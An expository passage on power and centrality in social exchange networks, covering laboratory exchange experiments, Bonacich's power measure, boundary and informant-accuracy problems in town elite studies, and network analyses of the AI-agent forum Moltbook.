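Cook and colleagues divided 100 students into 20 groups of five. Each group formed the chain F1–E1–D–E2–F2. In each of 27 periods, neighbours in the chain could negotiate over how to divide 24 points. Each person could make only one deal per period, so the relations were negatively connected.

The two Fs could also deal with each other, but they had only 8 points to divide. The value of a tie matters because a researcher who recorded this weak tie as equal to the others would draw the network as a ring and predict no differences in power.

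The students knew their own possible partners but not the shape of the whole network. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel 2016), says that Cook and colleagues restricted information to limit the effect of people's preference for equal outcomes. If D had known that E1 was earning twice as much, D might have refused a deal out of annoyance, and the results would have reflected ideas of fairness as well as position in the network.

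Closeness and betweenness predict that D will be the most powerful, followed by the Es and then the Fs. Dependence predicts that the Es will be the most powerful and that D will be as weak as the Fs.

In the last nine periods, the Es averaged 15.26 points in deals with D and 16.18 in deals with the Fs, where an equal split would have been 12. D therefore averaged 8.74 points per deal, and the two Fs, at the ends of the chain, averaged 7.82. Two measures of centrality ranked D first, but it did little better than the Fs.

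The Es' advantage took time to develop. Bonacich reports that over the whole experiment they averaged 13.97 points against D and 15.43 against the Fs, less than they earned in the last nine periods. *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* (Skvoretz and Zhang, 1997) describes the mechanism that the leading theories assume, in which people who keep getting deals raise their demands and people who keep missing out lower theirs. Nobody has to understand the network for this to work, since an F who went without a deal last time only has to offer a bit more this time.

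### Why the centre is weak

Each deal takes two people, so a group of five can make at most two deals per period, and at least one person is always left out. Every 24-point deal involves an E, so if a group makes two 24-point deals, both Es have a partner and the person left out is D or one of the Fs.

Suppose D asks E1 for an equal split. E1 can turn to F1, who has no other partner for a 24-point deal and will accept less than 12 to avoid missing out. D can try E2 instead, but E2 can turn to F2. D and each E have two partners, but only the Es have a partner who badly needs the deal.

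Park and Vasilescu (2023), in *Power and Centrality in Social Exchange*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, calculate that an E can demand up to 20 points from an F, because the F can expect about 4 from an even split with the other F. The E can then ask D to match that. On average, the students never got close to 20. They may have needed more than 27 periods, or some may have been reluctant to push a partner that far, even without knowing what everyone earned.

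Cook and colleagues also simulated the chain and three larger networks on a computer, with 50 groups for each network. In the larger networks, D is in the middle with ties to three Es. Each E has one, two or three Fs of its own, depending on the network, for a total of seven, ten or thirteen actors.

| Actors in the network | Ds and Fs per E | E's average against D | E's average against F |
|---|---|---|---|
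| 5 | 1.5 | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 | 3.33 | 19.34 | 20.00 |

The Es did best in all four networks, even the one with seven actors, where D has three ties and each E has only two. Their profits rose with the number of people competing for each E, as the theory of dependence suggests. Network size alone doesn't explain their profits, since they earned less with seven actors than with five.

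The simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment, because the programmers chose the rules the actors bargained by. They show that the same logic can apply in a larger network if people follow those rules.

### A measure that can favour either position

Bonacich did not conclude that centrality was useless. He proposed a family of measures in which well-connected partners can either help an actor or hurt it. With $A$ for the matrix of ties, $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, and $c$ for the scores, the formula is

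$$c=\alpha A\mathbf{1}+\beta Ac$$

The first term scores each actor by its number of ties. The second adds its partners' scores, multiplied by $\beta$. The constant $\alpha$ only sets the scale.

If $\beta$ is positive, partners with high scores raise an actor's score. In a communication network, $\beta$ can be the probability that a person who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=1$, D sends 2 messages directly. The two Es have four ties in total, including those back to D, so they pass on 1.2 more on average. The next round adds 0.54, and the total eventually reaches 4.38.

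A positive $\beta$ also suits a chain of command, where an order can travel down several levels. Bonacich quotes a critic of an older, related index who said that it would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president. That happens if only direct subordinates count toward a person's score. In a firm where the president has one subordinate, who in turn has two, the president scores higher than that subordinate once $\beta$ rises above 0.5.

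If $\beta$ is negative, the same chain gives very different results. Partners with high scores lower an actor's score, because they have other people to deal with.

| Position | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=-0.3$ | $\beta=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.38 | 2 | 1.10 | 0 |
| E1, E2 | 3.97 | 2 | 1.51 | 2 |
| F1, F2 | 2.19 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |

At $\beta=-0.5$, the scores match the prediction from dependence exactly: the Es score highest, and D scores the same as the Fs. At $\beta=-0.3$, D is weaker than the Es but stronger than the Fs, which is closer to what happened. The Es earned less from D than from the Fs in the experiment and in all four simulations. Bonacich points out that his measure allows for this difference, while the experimenters' hypothesis did not.

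However, the measure works poorly for the seven-actor network. Each actor's partners have twice as many ties in total as the actor itself, so weighting ties by partners' scores doesn't change the actors' relative scores. D, the Es and the Fs score in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 for every $\beta$, although the Es earned the most. Bonacich dealt with this by letting the Fs count towards the Es' scores but not the reverse, and he admitted that the solution was ad hoc.

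Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. In the scores that Park and Vasilescu reproduce, $-0.2$ gives the observed order in the networks of five, ten and thirteen actors. At $-0.4$, the Es still rank highest, but D incorrectly drops below the Fs in the two larger networks. Rodan, in *Choosing the ‘β’ Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, notes that the literature offers little guidance on the choice. A researcher who tries values until the scores match the reputations in a town has only described those reputations. The test is much better if the researcher sets at least the sign in advance, by finding out whether a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another.

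Even with the right $\beta$, the formula counts only ties within the network. Bonacich warns that it may be very misleading if actors differ in what they have to offer or in their contacts outside the network.

### Coalitions, favours and several partners at once

Some later experiments changed the rules in ways that made the laboratory more like a town. In 1984 Cook and Gillmore let two weak participants form a coalition against a stronger one. Neuhofer and colleagues report that such coalitions formed more often when the imbalance was greater, and that the coalition and the strong participant then split the profits almost equally. The clinics' agreement not to compete for a donor is a similar coalition, so a funder that looks dominant on a map may have less power if its grantees talk to each other.

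Cook and Yamagishi also turned the idea of dependence into a theory that predicts how many points each person should get. When David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared the predictions of ten theories in 2008, it came ninth. The best theory combined an index of network position with how strongly people resist bad terms. Willer had helped develop that theory, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The low ranking doesn't change the result that the Es beat D, but it suggests that dependence predicts who gains better than it predicts the exact division.

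Most of this research concerns negatively connected networks. Yamagishi, Gillmore and Cook extended the theory in 1988 to positively connected networks and to mixtures of the two. They argued that power in positively connected networks depends on which resource is scarce. If the town has plenty of cafés but only one baker, the baker can set the terms, even though the café stands between the baker and the customers and has the higher betweenness.

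In 1996, Kazuo Yamaguchi proposed a model that covers both kinds of network, and he found support for it in other researchers' experiments. But the model relies on market theory, which assumes so many traders that no single one affects the price, while an exchange experiment has only a handful. Neuhofer and colleagues report that nobody developed the model further after sharp criticism of its methods.

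The meaning of "positive" has also shifted. Neuhofer and colleagues use it for networks in which people may deal with more than one partner per round and each deal is independent of the rest, but in the café example the second deal is impossible without the first. Two experiments on "positive" networks may therefore disagree because their participants followed different rules.

A stricter form of the café's problem arises when someone must deal with several partners to get anything at all. *Inclusion and ordering*, an experimental study, calls this position "inclusively connected". One example is a developer who needs two adjoining plots for a supermarket. Either owner can hold out for more, because one plot is useless without the other. The developer is the only person with ties to both owners, but here that weakens the developer's position.

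The students in the 1983 experiment made binding deals, while people in a town often do each other favours without agreeing on what they will get in return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared the two kinds of exchange in the laboratory. The researchers predicted that people would use power less when exchanging favours, and the results partly supported their specific predictions. A mayor who helps a builder in the hope of support next year may not know what a better offer would be, so the Es' advantage might be smaller in a town than in an experiment with explicit offers.

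### Grants, news and votes

A town's organizations could easily form this chain. Suppose E1 and E2 are foundations that each pay for one project a year. D is a well-known charity in contact with both, while F1 and F2 are small charities that each know only one foundation. D is at the centre of the map. But either foundation can fund its small charity instead, and that charity will accept more conditions because it has nowhere else to apply. D then has to accept similar conditions or risk getting nothing.

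Now suppose the five organizations exchange news about the council's plans. E1 can tell both D and F1 what it has heard, and neither loses anything by the other knowing. The ties are the same, but D's central position is now an advantage because D hears from both halves of the town and can pass news between them.

The sociologist David Schaefer, then at the University of Arizona, argued that such differences depend on the resource itself. The National Science Foundation's description of the grant for his experiment classifies resources by whether they can be copied and whether a recipient can pass them on to another partner. He planned to have about 160 people exchange four types of resource, one for each combination of these properties. The four types correspond roughly to things that leaders and organizations exchange in towns.

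| | Recipient can pass it on | Recipient cannot pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Giver can copy it | News | Public endorsement |
| Giver cannot copy it | Money | Vote on a motion |

Schaefer reports on a web page, *Social Exchange Networks* (the same title as the review), that the positions with the most power were rarely the ones that collected the most diverse resources. A newspaper may therefore know more about a town than anyone else but be unable to get much from the people it knows, while a foundation with a few desperate applicants can demand a lot from them but learn very little.

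This makes the 1983 experiment a weaker objection to the Altneustadt study than it first appears. Laumann and Pappi based their expectation about the centre mainly on discussion of community affairs, and a leader who discusses the budget with one person can usually discuss it with others too. The experiment is a stronger objection to finding influence in a map of business contacts, where a contract for one firm is often a loss for its rival. News can also lose value when it is shared, as with a tip about land that will soon be worth more, which is valuable only while few people have it.

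A central position can also be weak where the actors don't bargain over points. Bonacich describes a study he and William Roy made of American railroads in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in which they counted railroads as linked if they shared directors. The firms at the centres of separate communities of interest held the power. The railroads in the middle of the whole network were on the edge of all of these communities and were not particularly important. Altneustadt had rival party cliques, and a leader with friends on both sides could have been in a similar position.

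The laboratory experiments also fix who can deal with whom, while people in towns can form new connections, as when a small charity writes to a second foundation. If enough of the Fs could approach another E, the Es would have to compete for them and would lose some of their advantage. Neuhofer and colleagues report later work showing that power declines as a network becomes denser. They also note that the theories can usually handle at most 12 actors, partly because the calculations become too complex, so a researcher couldn't simply apply them to the 46 leaders of Altneustadt.

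Votes can form either kind of connection, depending on how many somebody needs. If a mayor needs one more vote and any of four council members could provide it, the mayor can play them off against each other. If the mayor needs all four, each can hold out for more, as the owners of the two plots can. The mayor has the same four ties in both cases, so a researcher would also have to know how the council is divided on the motion.

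## Missing actors and misreported ties

In the laboratory, experimenters decide who belongs to the network and who can deal with whom, so their map of it is correct. A researcher studying a town has to find these things out and can get either wrong. A mistake about one person can also distort other people's scores, because path distance and betweenness depend on routes through others.

### Who belongs on the map

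In a 1983 chapter, Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky named the first difficulty the boundary specification problem. They observed that some researchers use the boundary that members recognize, as when a street gang knows who belongs to it, while others draw a boundary to suit their own question. They called the first approach realist and the second nominalist. A town's elite falls somewhere in between, since it has no membership list but its leaders usually have some idea of whom they have to take into account. The researchers in Altneustadt drew on the leaders' judgment as well as on a list of offices.

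The researcher also needs a rule for whom to include. Marin and Wellman (2011) describe the three rules in the 1983 chapter, which select people by position, event or relation. Suppose a town is fighting over a new bypass. A researcher who goes by position lists the council, the planning office and the head of the chamber of commerce, but misses a farmer who leads the opposition but holds no office. A researcher who goes by event lists everyone who spoke at the hearings, which includes the farmer but not a landowner who got the route moved before the first hearing. A researcher who goes by relation asks the mayor whom he talks to about the road, then asks those people the same question, and so on. This may well turn up the landowner, unless the people asked choose not to mention him. But the list can keep growing until the researcher decides to stop, and starting with the farmer instead of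 the mayor may produce different names.

The best rule depends on the question. Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, take from Laumann and his co-authors the principle that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system or mechanism under study. A list of local leaders may fit a study of friendships but be wrong for a study of who decides whether the paper mill stays open.

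Suppose three managers run the mill, the newspaper and the biggest bank, and have no dealings with each other. A map of local leaders would show no connection between them. But if a company in another state owns all three businesses, and each manager phones its head office every week, any two of them are really two steps apart, with the owner in between. The owner can also close the mill. A researcher who has left the owner out will probably attribute the closure to the mill's manager, who may have argued against it. State agencies can go missing in the same way. In Chicago, a list confined to organizations in Auburn Gresham would omit the Illinois Department of Transportation, despite its part in the campaign for a railway station. (A map of messages among AI agents can likewise omit the people who run them.)

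Adding every relevant outsider isn't practical either, since each has contacts of their own, most of whom have nothing to do with the town. Nowell, Velez and colleagues, in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, warn that network measures are highly sensitive to where researchers draw the boundary, which gets harder to determine as the problem gets more complex. A school closure may involve a few dozen people, while a housing shortage involves builders, banks, courts and several levels of government.

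Pappi returned to the question in *Boundary specification and structural models of elite systems* (1984), which revisits the idea of the social circle. The sociologist Charles Kadushin had used this term in the 1960s for a set of people who are linked through common contacts and interests but have no formal membership. A circle has no sharp edge, so if a newspaper editor has lunch with two of its members, a researcher could reasonably count the editor in or out. People near the edge will also look less central than they are, because many of their contacts fall outside the researcher's list. For example, a plant manager with two friends in the local elite and thirty at head office has a degree of 2 in the town's recorded network.

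### What people remember about their contacts

Even if a map includes the right people, its ties usually come from their memories. In the 1970s the anthropologist Russell Bernard and the applied mathematician Peter Killworth, later joined by Lee Sailer, began comparing those memories with records of actual contact. They studied groups whose contacts left a trace or could be observed, including deaf people who wrote to each other by teletype, ham radio operators, a commercial office and a student fraternity.

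Bernard, Killworth and Sailer ran their most closely recorded experiment between December 1978 and April 1979 on an early messaging system for scientists. *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V* describes how the computer interviewed 57 paid volunteers when they logged in. It asked each volunteer to list the people they had communicated with during a certain period, which could be the day before, a whole month, or a single day two months earlier. The researchers then compared the list with the system's record of private messages.

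The volunteers recalled 2.5 people on average, but had been in contact with 6.0. They forgot about two thirds of their contacts, and they had exchanged no messages with about 30 per cent of the people they named. One volunteer listed 48 people for a period that included no contact with any of them. They did not do much better on the people they wrote to most. They picked the wrong person as their most frequent contact more than half the time, and over 40 per cent of the names in their top three did not belong there. Even when the computer asked about a session that had ended no more than 20 minutes earlier, only 20 of 35 answers about the most frequent contact were correct.

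The other groups gave similar results, so the new medium is unlikely to explain the inaccuracy. In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984) review all seven experiments and report that people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. Ham radio operators usually kept logs of their conversations, yet were no more accurate than anyone else. More recent contacts were somewhat easier to recall, but recency explained only 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

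They also found that asking people whom they liked produced about the same answers as asking whom they talked to. If leaders in the Altneustadt study likewise gave much the same names in answer to different questions, its three separate networks of contacts will look more alike than they really were.

Asking both people about a tie is an obvious check, but the researcher then has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each person forgets two thirds of their contacts, independently of the other. If the researcher accepts only ties that both people report, the map includes one real tie in nine. Accepting ties that either person reports raises this to five in nine, but also adds every tie that either person imagined.

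Showing people a list of names, as the researchers did in Washington and in the nine Chicago neighbourhoods, helps them remember whom they know. *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (Brewer 2000) tabulates studies that compared the people someone could name unprompted with those they recognized. In one, 16 Americans recalled 10 per cent of the people they knew but 42 per cent of those they knew well. Unprompted recall therefore loses mostly weak ties. Granovetter argued that these are often the ties that carry news between circles, so a map based on unprompted recall will tend to make a town look more divided than it is.

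### Regulars and visitors

Linton Freeman thought the errors followed a pattern. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used principles from the psychology of memory to predict the kinds of mistakes people would make. After one session of a university seminar series, they asked attendees who else had been there. People tended to name regulars who had missed that session and to forget occasional visitors who had come. Their mistakes reflected a good idea of who usually attended.

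On this view, a researcher should ask leaders about their usual contacts, not about last week's. Neal et al. (2016) summarize the dispute similarly, saying that people struggle to report specific interactions but may be more accurate about stable, long-term ones. Some of the evidence from the messaging system fits this view. When users answered questions about a single day, they were slightly more accurate about a day two months ago than about one two weeks or a month ago. This could be chance, but several users explained that when they couldn't remember a day, they listed the people they usually talked to. Still, users' answers about those distant days were at least 70 per cent wrong.

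Bernard and colleagues also found that people as a group seemed to know certain broad facts about who communicated, even though individuals were unreliable about their own contacts. Kimball Romney and his associates reanalysed the data and got more encouraging results. Romney and Susan Weller developed a way to identify the more accurate informants from patterns in the answers, without observing anyone's behaviour. But Bernard and colleagues point out that this method doesn't show how accurate the best informants are. I would also expect gossip to cause errors in a town with rival cliques, since members of one clique may agree with each other about the mayor's friends and all be wrong.

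People who remember their usual pattern of contact can also leave out the contact that mattered. In an experiment that Bernard and colleagues describe, people who had recently heard a talk were asked what colour the chalkboard was. Most said green, like every other chalkboard on campus, but it was blue. A leader who is asked whom he consulted about a new school may similarly name the head of the school committee, because people normally consult the head. If he actually settled the matter with a brother-in-law in the building trade, the network map will show a tie to the committee head instead.

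### How far the scores move

Suppose a researcher studying the chain F1–E1–D–E2–F2 leaves out E1. F1 then has no ties, so ordinary closeness no longer works. The table instead uses harmonic centrality, which sums 1 divided by the distance to each other person and counts anyone unreachable as 0.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 → 1 | 4 → 0 | 3.00 → 1.50 |
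| E2 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 2.83 → 2.00 |
| F2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 2.08 → 1.50 |
| F1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2.08 → 0 |

D drops from the middle of the network to the same position as F2, and E2 moves to the middle although it has gained no contacts. F1 appears to have no contacts at all. A researcher studying dependence would also be misled, because D now appears to have no alternative to E2.

Leaving out someone marginal can change the rankings too. Without F1, the chain is E1–D–E2–F2, and D and E2 tie for first place on every measure in the table.

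The damage is much smaller if E1 is on the list but refuses to be interviewed. F1 and D can both report their ties to E1, and the map stays intact if the researcher counts ties that only one person reports. If the organizations in the Towertown network had also answered questions about the 36 missing ones, the researchers would have had at least one report on about nine in ten pairs, instead of fewer than half.

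Other researchers have run such tests on a large scale by deleting part of a network they can treat as complete and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Elizabeth Costenbader and Thomas Valente did this in 2003. The blog Econometric Sense (2012) quotes their conclusion that the correlations were relatively high but that there were sometimes "substantial absolute differences". Both can be true at once, because if a survey misses exactly half of everyone's contacts, every degree is half its true value but the ranking is still correct.

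In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006), Stephen Borgatti, Kathleen Carley and David Krackhardt added false people and ties to networks as well as deleting real ones. They report that the accuracy of centrality scores declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, so researchers should be able to calculate margins of error for the scores. However, they used random networks and random errors. Errors in a town study are rarely random, since a list of local leaders leaves out every outside owner.

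Data errors seem to affect degree least and betweenness most. Lucchese introduced 15 kinds of data problem, such as misspelled names and spurious companies, into six networks of company boards and found degree far more resistant than betweenness or harmonic centrality. Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, give a mathematical reason for part of this. They prove that in networks whose ties have different strengths, degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality are stable, meaning that small changes in the ties can cause only limited changes in the scores, but betweenness is not. If one route between two people is slightly shorter than another, betweenness counts only the people on the shorter route, so a tiny change in one tie can shift the count to someone else.

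Degree is the measure least affected by errors in the data, but it is also the least useful for identifying a go-between. In the invented town of two hostile parties, the notary G has ties only to the leaders, A and B. If the interviews miss the tie between A and G, A's degree falls from 5 to 4 and A still looks like a leader. But G's betweenness falls from 25 to 0, and G becomes indistinguishable from B's followers. If the researcher counts a tie only when both people report it, one person's lapse of memory is enough to remove the evidence that G is the town's coordinator.

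Results also vary from one network to another. Shvydun's *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* tested 16 centrality measures on 113 real networks and found some of them highly vulnerable to missing data. Missing data can also distort comparisons between whole towns. Kossinets's *Effects of missing data in social networks* (2006) simulated gaps in a network of physicists who had coauthored papers and found that the choice of boundary could greatly change figures for the network as a whole.

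*Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how fragile a particular map is. The researcher assumes a kind and amount of error, applies it to the observed network, and sees how much the ranking changes. With the Altneustadt data, one could delete five of the 46 leaders at random, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the same person was the most central. If that person kept changing, the original ranking should be given little weight. But even a stable ranking could be wrong if, for example, the town's mill belonged to someone in another state who was never listed, because the test can only remove people who were on the list.

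## Interaction networks among AI agents

An online forum stores every comment, so researchers can map who talks to whom without relying on anyone's memory. Since early 2026 they have been able to map interactions among AI agents this way. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for its owner, for example by running code or sending messages. Most of the maps cover Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called "submolts", while people are only supposed to watch.

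By its own figures, Moltbook grew very fast. When Meta bought it in March, it claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents and over 13 million comments, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. But owners had verified just under 200,000 of those agents, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a set of more than 4 million posts. The 78 days of daily records in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) show no visible change in posting or commenting around 10 March, the date of the purchase. The forum is still running, but most of the network studies use data from its first two weeks.

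### Comments as ties

In these maps, a comment is a tie from the agent that wrote it to the agent it answers. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the first twelve days. The forum's public interface provided only comments made directly on a post, at most 100 per post, so every tie on this map runs from a commenter to the agent that wrote the post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also includes replies to comments, with a tie from the replier to the commenter.

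This affects reciprocity, the share of ties that the other agent returns. If agent A comments on agent B's post and B answers underneath, Li, Ma and colleagues record a tie in each direction. Price and colleagues record only A's comment, so on their map B can return the tie only by commenting on one of A's posts. They found a reciprocity of about 1 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent when the map included replies. The higher figure amounts to about 13,500 mutual pairs, and the data contained 19,580 replies, so replies could explain most of the gap. The agents seem to have conversed little by either measure, since there were 25 comments for every reply.

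The studies also disagree about clustering, which measures how often an agent's contacts are in contact with each other. Li, Ma and colleagues report 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.11, but from only 3,050 posts. A small sample can lower clustering even if the agents behave the same way. If it keeps each tie with a probability of one half, a pair of ties that share an agent remains one time in four, while a triangle, which has three ties, remains one time in eight. The share of such pairs that belong to a triangle therefore falls by half.

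The figures that Ting and colleagues give imply a map of roughly 380 agents, which fell into 366 strongly connected components. Condensation merges each such component into a single point, as it did with leaders in Altneustadt, but here it would merge almost no agents because hardly any two could reach each other in both directions.

All the studies found that a few agents received much of the attention. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped comments and replies from the first few days and found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Votes were far more concentrated. Price and colleagues calculated that 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of the upvotes. The forum publishes only vote totals, so researchers can't map who voted for whom.

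Hou and Ji also compared Moltbook with networks of people online and found that it had more clustering than nearly all of them. To check whether a few very busy agents alone could have produced this, they rewired the network at random while keeping each agent's number of ties. Clustering was much lower in the rewired versions, so the agents' choice of partners mattered too.

Betweenness can exaggerate the importance of agents that comment heavily. In the network that Li, Ma and colleagues mapped, one of the 22,021 agents had 16,879 ties. An agent's betweenness had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of agents it had commented on, but only 0.41 with the number that had commented on it. A program that comments on everything will therefore look like an important go-between, even if everyone ignores it. A town leader can't meet individually with 16,000 people, so the same score in a town is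 better evidence that others wanted the contact.

### PageRank

Several of these studies rank agents by PageRank, a measure that Google's founders devised for web pages. Each agent divides its own score equally among the agents it comments on. A comment therefore counts for more if it comes from an agent with a high score, and for less if that agent comments on many others. With $N$ for the number of agents and $k_u^{\text{out}}$ for the number of agents that $u$ comments on, the score of agent $v$ is

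$$PR(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{PR(u)}{k_u^{\text{out}}}$$

where the sum covers every agent $u$ that has commented on $v$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. The first term gives every agent a small equal share, so an agent that receives no comments still has a score.

Suppose that X, Y and Z all comment on W, and that W comments only on X.

| Agent | PageRank | PageRank if W also comments on Y and Z |
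|---|---|---|
| W | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| X | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Y, Z | 0.04 | 0.17 |

X receives comments from one agent and W from three, but their scores are almost the same because W passes its whole score to X. If W also comments on the other two, X loses more than half of its score, even though its own ties haven't changed.

On Moltbook, an agent's PageRank mostly reflected how many other agents had commented on its posts. Price and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the two. An agent named eudaemon_0 ranked first in both their map and the one that included replies. It presents itself as a guide for other agents, so its popularity is plausible. But PageRank treats every comment as an endorsement, so an advertisement pasted under a post counts as much as a thoughtful answer.

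### Position, reputation and change on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence using methods similar to those of the town studies. They measured agents' positions, asked who was influential, and checked whether contact changed what agents wrote. Their data covered 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the forum's opening to 8 February.

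Li, Li and Zhou drew a separate map for each day and calculated PageRank on it. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. They also looked for "supernodes", agents with far higher scores than the rest, by sorting the scores and cutting the list at the largest gap. They found fewer than ten on any day, and different agents held these positions on different days.

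Some of this follows from the number of agents on the map. The first day's map had only 19, so the top ten would have held more than half of the total score even if all 19 had scored equally. On 4 February there were 23,262 agents, and with equal scores any ten would have held 0.04 per cent. The supernode count is also hard to interpret, because every ranking has a largest gap and so produces at least one supernode.

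The turnover is better evidence that nobody led the forum, but a day is a short period. A daily map of phone calls in Altneustadt would probably also have put different people on top each day, even while the same people ran the town. Over the whole period, eudaemon_0 received more comments than any other agent, but only about one in 400, so it hardly dominated the forum.

To measure reputation, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts in the voice of a newcomer. They wrote three versions of each of three questions (which accounts to follow, which posts to read, and what the community was about) and posted each version in five submolts. Only 15 posts received comments, and only five of those had comments that named an account or a post. Most of the names were invalid or inconsistent. One post received valid recommendations, but they differed.

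This is weak evidence about reputation, because only a third of these posts received a comment, compared with 81 per cent of posts on the forum as a whole. Hunter sat down with his informants in Atlanta and asked each of them who mattered, whereas a stranger's post on a busy forum is addressed to no one in particular and is easy to ignore. Also, only 15 of the 45 posts asked which accounts to follow. Asking a fixed sample of agents directly, several times each, would be closer to the reputational method.

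The test of contact is the most valuable. For each comment, Li, Li and Zhou took a set of the commenter's own posts from before it, for example 20, and the same number from after it. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, or vector, so that posts with similar content had similar vectors. They then calculated

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{after}}\cos(\mathbf v_p,\mathbf v^*)-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{before}}\cos(\mathbf v_p,\mathbf v^*)$$

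where $w$ is the number of posts in each set, $\mathbf v_p$ is the vector of the commenter's post $p$, and $\mathbf v^*$ is the vector of the post it commented on. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A positive $\Delta$ means that the commenter's later posts were more like the one it had commented on.

Two agents can also converge because everyone is discussing the same news, so Li, Li and Zhou repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on, as a baseline. The real changes centred on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline. Comparing sequences of words instead of vectors gave the same result.

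The researchers also found no sign that agents responded to votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive sets (of ten, for example) and checked whether the next set was closer to the posts with the most votes than to those with the fewest. It was not, and randomly shuffling the votes made almost no difference. Agents with more posts also changed less over time.

Dahl's definition of power requires a comparison with what B would otherwise have done. The baseline posts allow a rough version of that comparison, which the town studies lacked. The result is also a problem for using PageRank to measure influence. The comments that raise an agent's score had, on average, no measurable effect on what the commenters wrote next, so an agent could top the ranking without changing anyone's later posts.

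But a post could lead an agent to install a program, buy a token or hand over a password without changing what the agent writes about. The similarity measure can also miss a change of opinion, since posts for and against the same proposal use much of the same language. And some behaviour did appear in bulk on Moltbook, where Li, Li and Zhou saw thousands of posts that created new units of a cryptocurrency. They attribute these posts to incentives.

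The test also pools all comments, so it can't show whether comments on posts by high-ranking agents had more effect than comments on posts by obscure ones, as integrative centrality would predict. An average over hundreds of thousands of comments could hide the effect of a few influential agents.

### People behind the agents

An agent's owner can affect what it writes more than any other agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personalities and rules for posting. Some owners write precise instructions, and others leave the agent a lot of freedom. If an agent rereads the same file before every session, it will tend to return to the same subjects whatever it has just commented on. That could explain why contact had no effect. Li, Li and Zhou suggest that an agent's output depends mainly on its underlying model or first instructions.

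Instructions can also create the ties. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook and used a scheduler to start each one about every 20 minutes, for around 400 sessions in a week. The first step in the agents' shared instructions was to check for notifications and reply to any comments on their posts. If many owners use similar instructions, deleting that step could make a whole group of agents look less sociable, so reciprocity on a map that includes replies partly measures how owners write their instructions.

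People sometimes wrote the posts that appeared under agents' names on Moltbook. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* describes how somebody used a security flaw in the forum's database to publish a dramatic one. Price and colleagues therefore make no claims about who or what was behind an account.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish agents posting on their own from those directed by people. It measured how much the time between an agent's posts varied, on the assumption that a scheduled program posts regularly and a person doesn't. A security breach made it possible to test this, because the forum reset the agents' access and owners had to log them in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent posted irregularly, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. That fits the assumption, since people actively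 using their accounts would notice the outage first. The study also found that the famous posts about AI consciousness came mainly from accounts with signs of human involvement.

However, posting rhythm is least reliable for telling people from programs among the busiest accounts, which matter most on a map of comments. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of these accounts and found that 99 posted or commented irregularly. Yet their median intervals were under four minutes, and often under one, which is too fast for a person to sustain. The paper uses the usual measure of irregularity, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, and counts 0.7 or more as irregular. A program that posts every 30 seconds for an hour and then stops for five hours scores about 9, so it would count as irregular.

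Each node in a map of Moltbook is an account, and one person can have many accounts. Price and colleagues found a tight group of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency, Nano. The accounts might belong to 14 enthusiasts or to one. If they belong to one, the map shows one person's marketing as a community. A researcher studying a town has the same problem when the mill, the newspaper and the bank all belong to an owner who isn't on the researcher's list.

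An owner can also easily inflate an agent's PageRank by registering extra accounts. In a large forum, an agent that receives no comments has a score of $0.15/N$. If its owner registers ten more accounts that comment only on it, each passes on 85 per cent of its own $0.15/N$, and the agent's score becomes 9.5 times as high without a comment from any other owner's agent.

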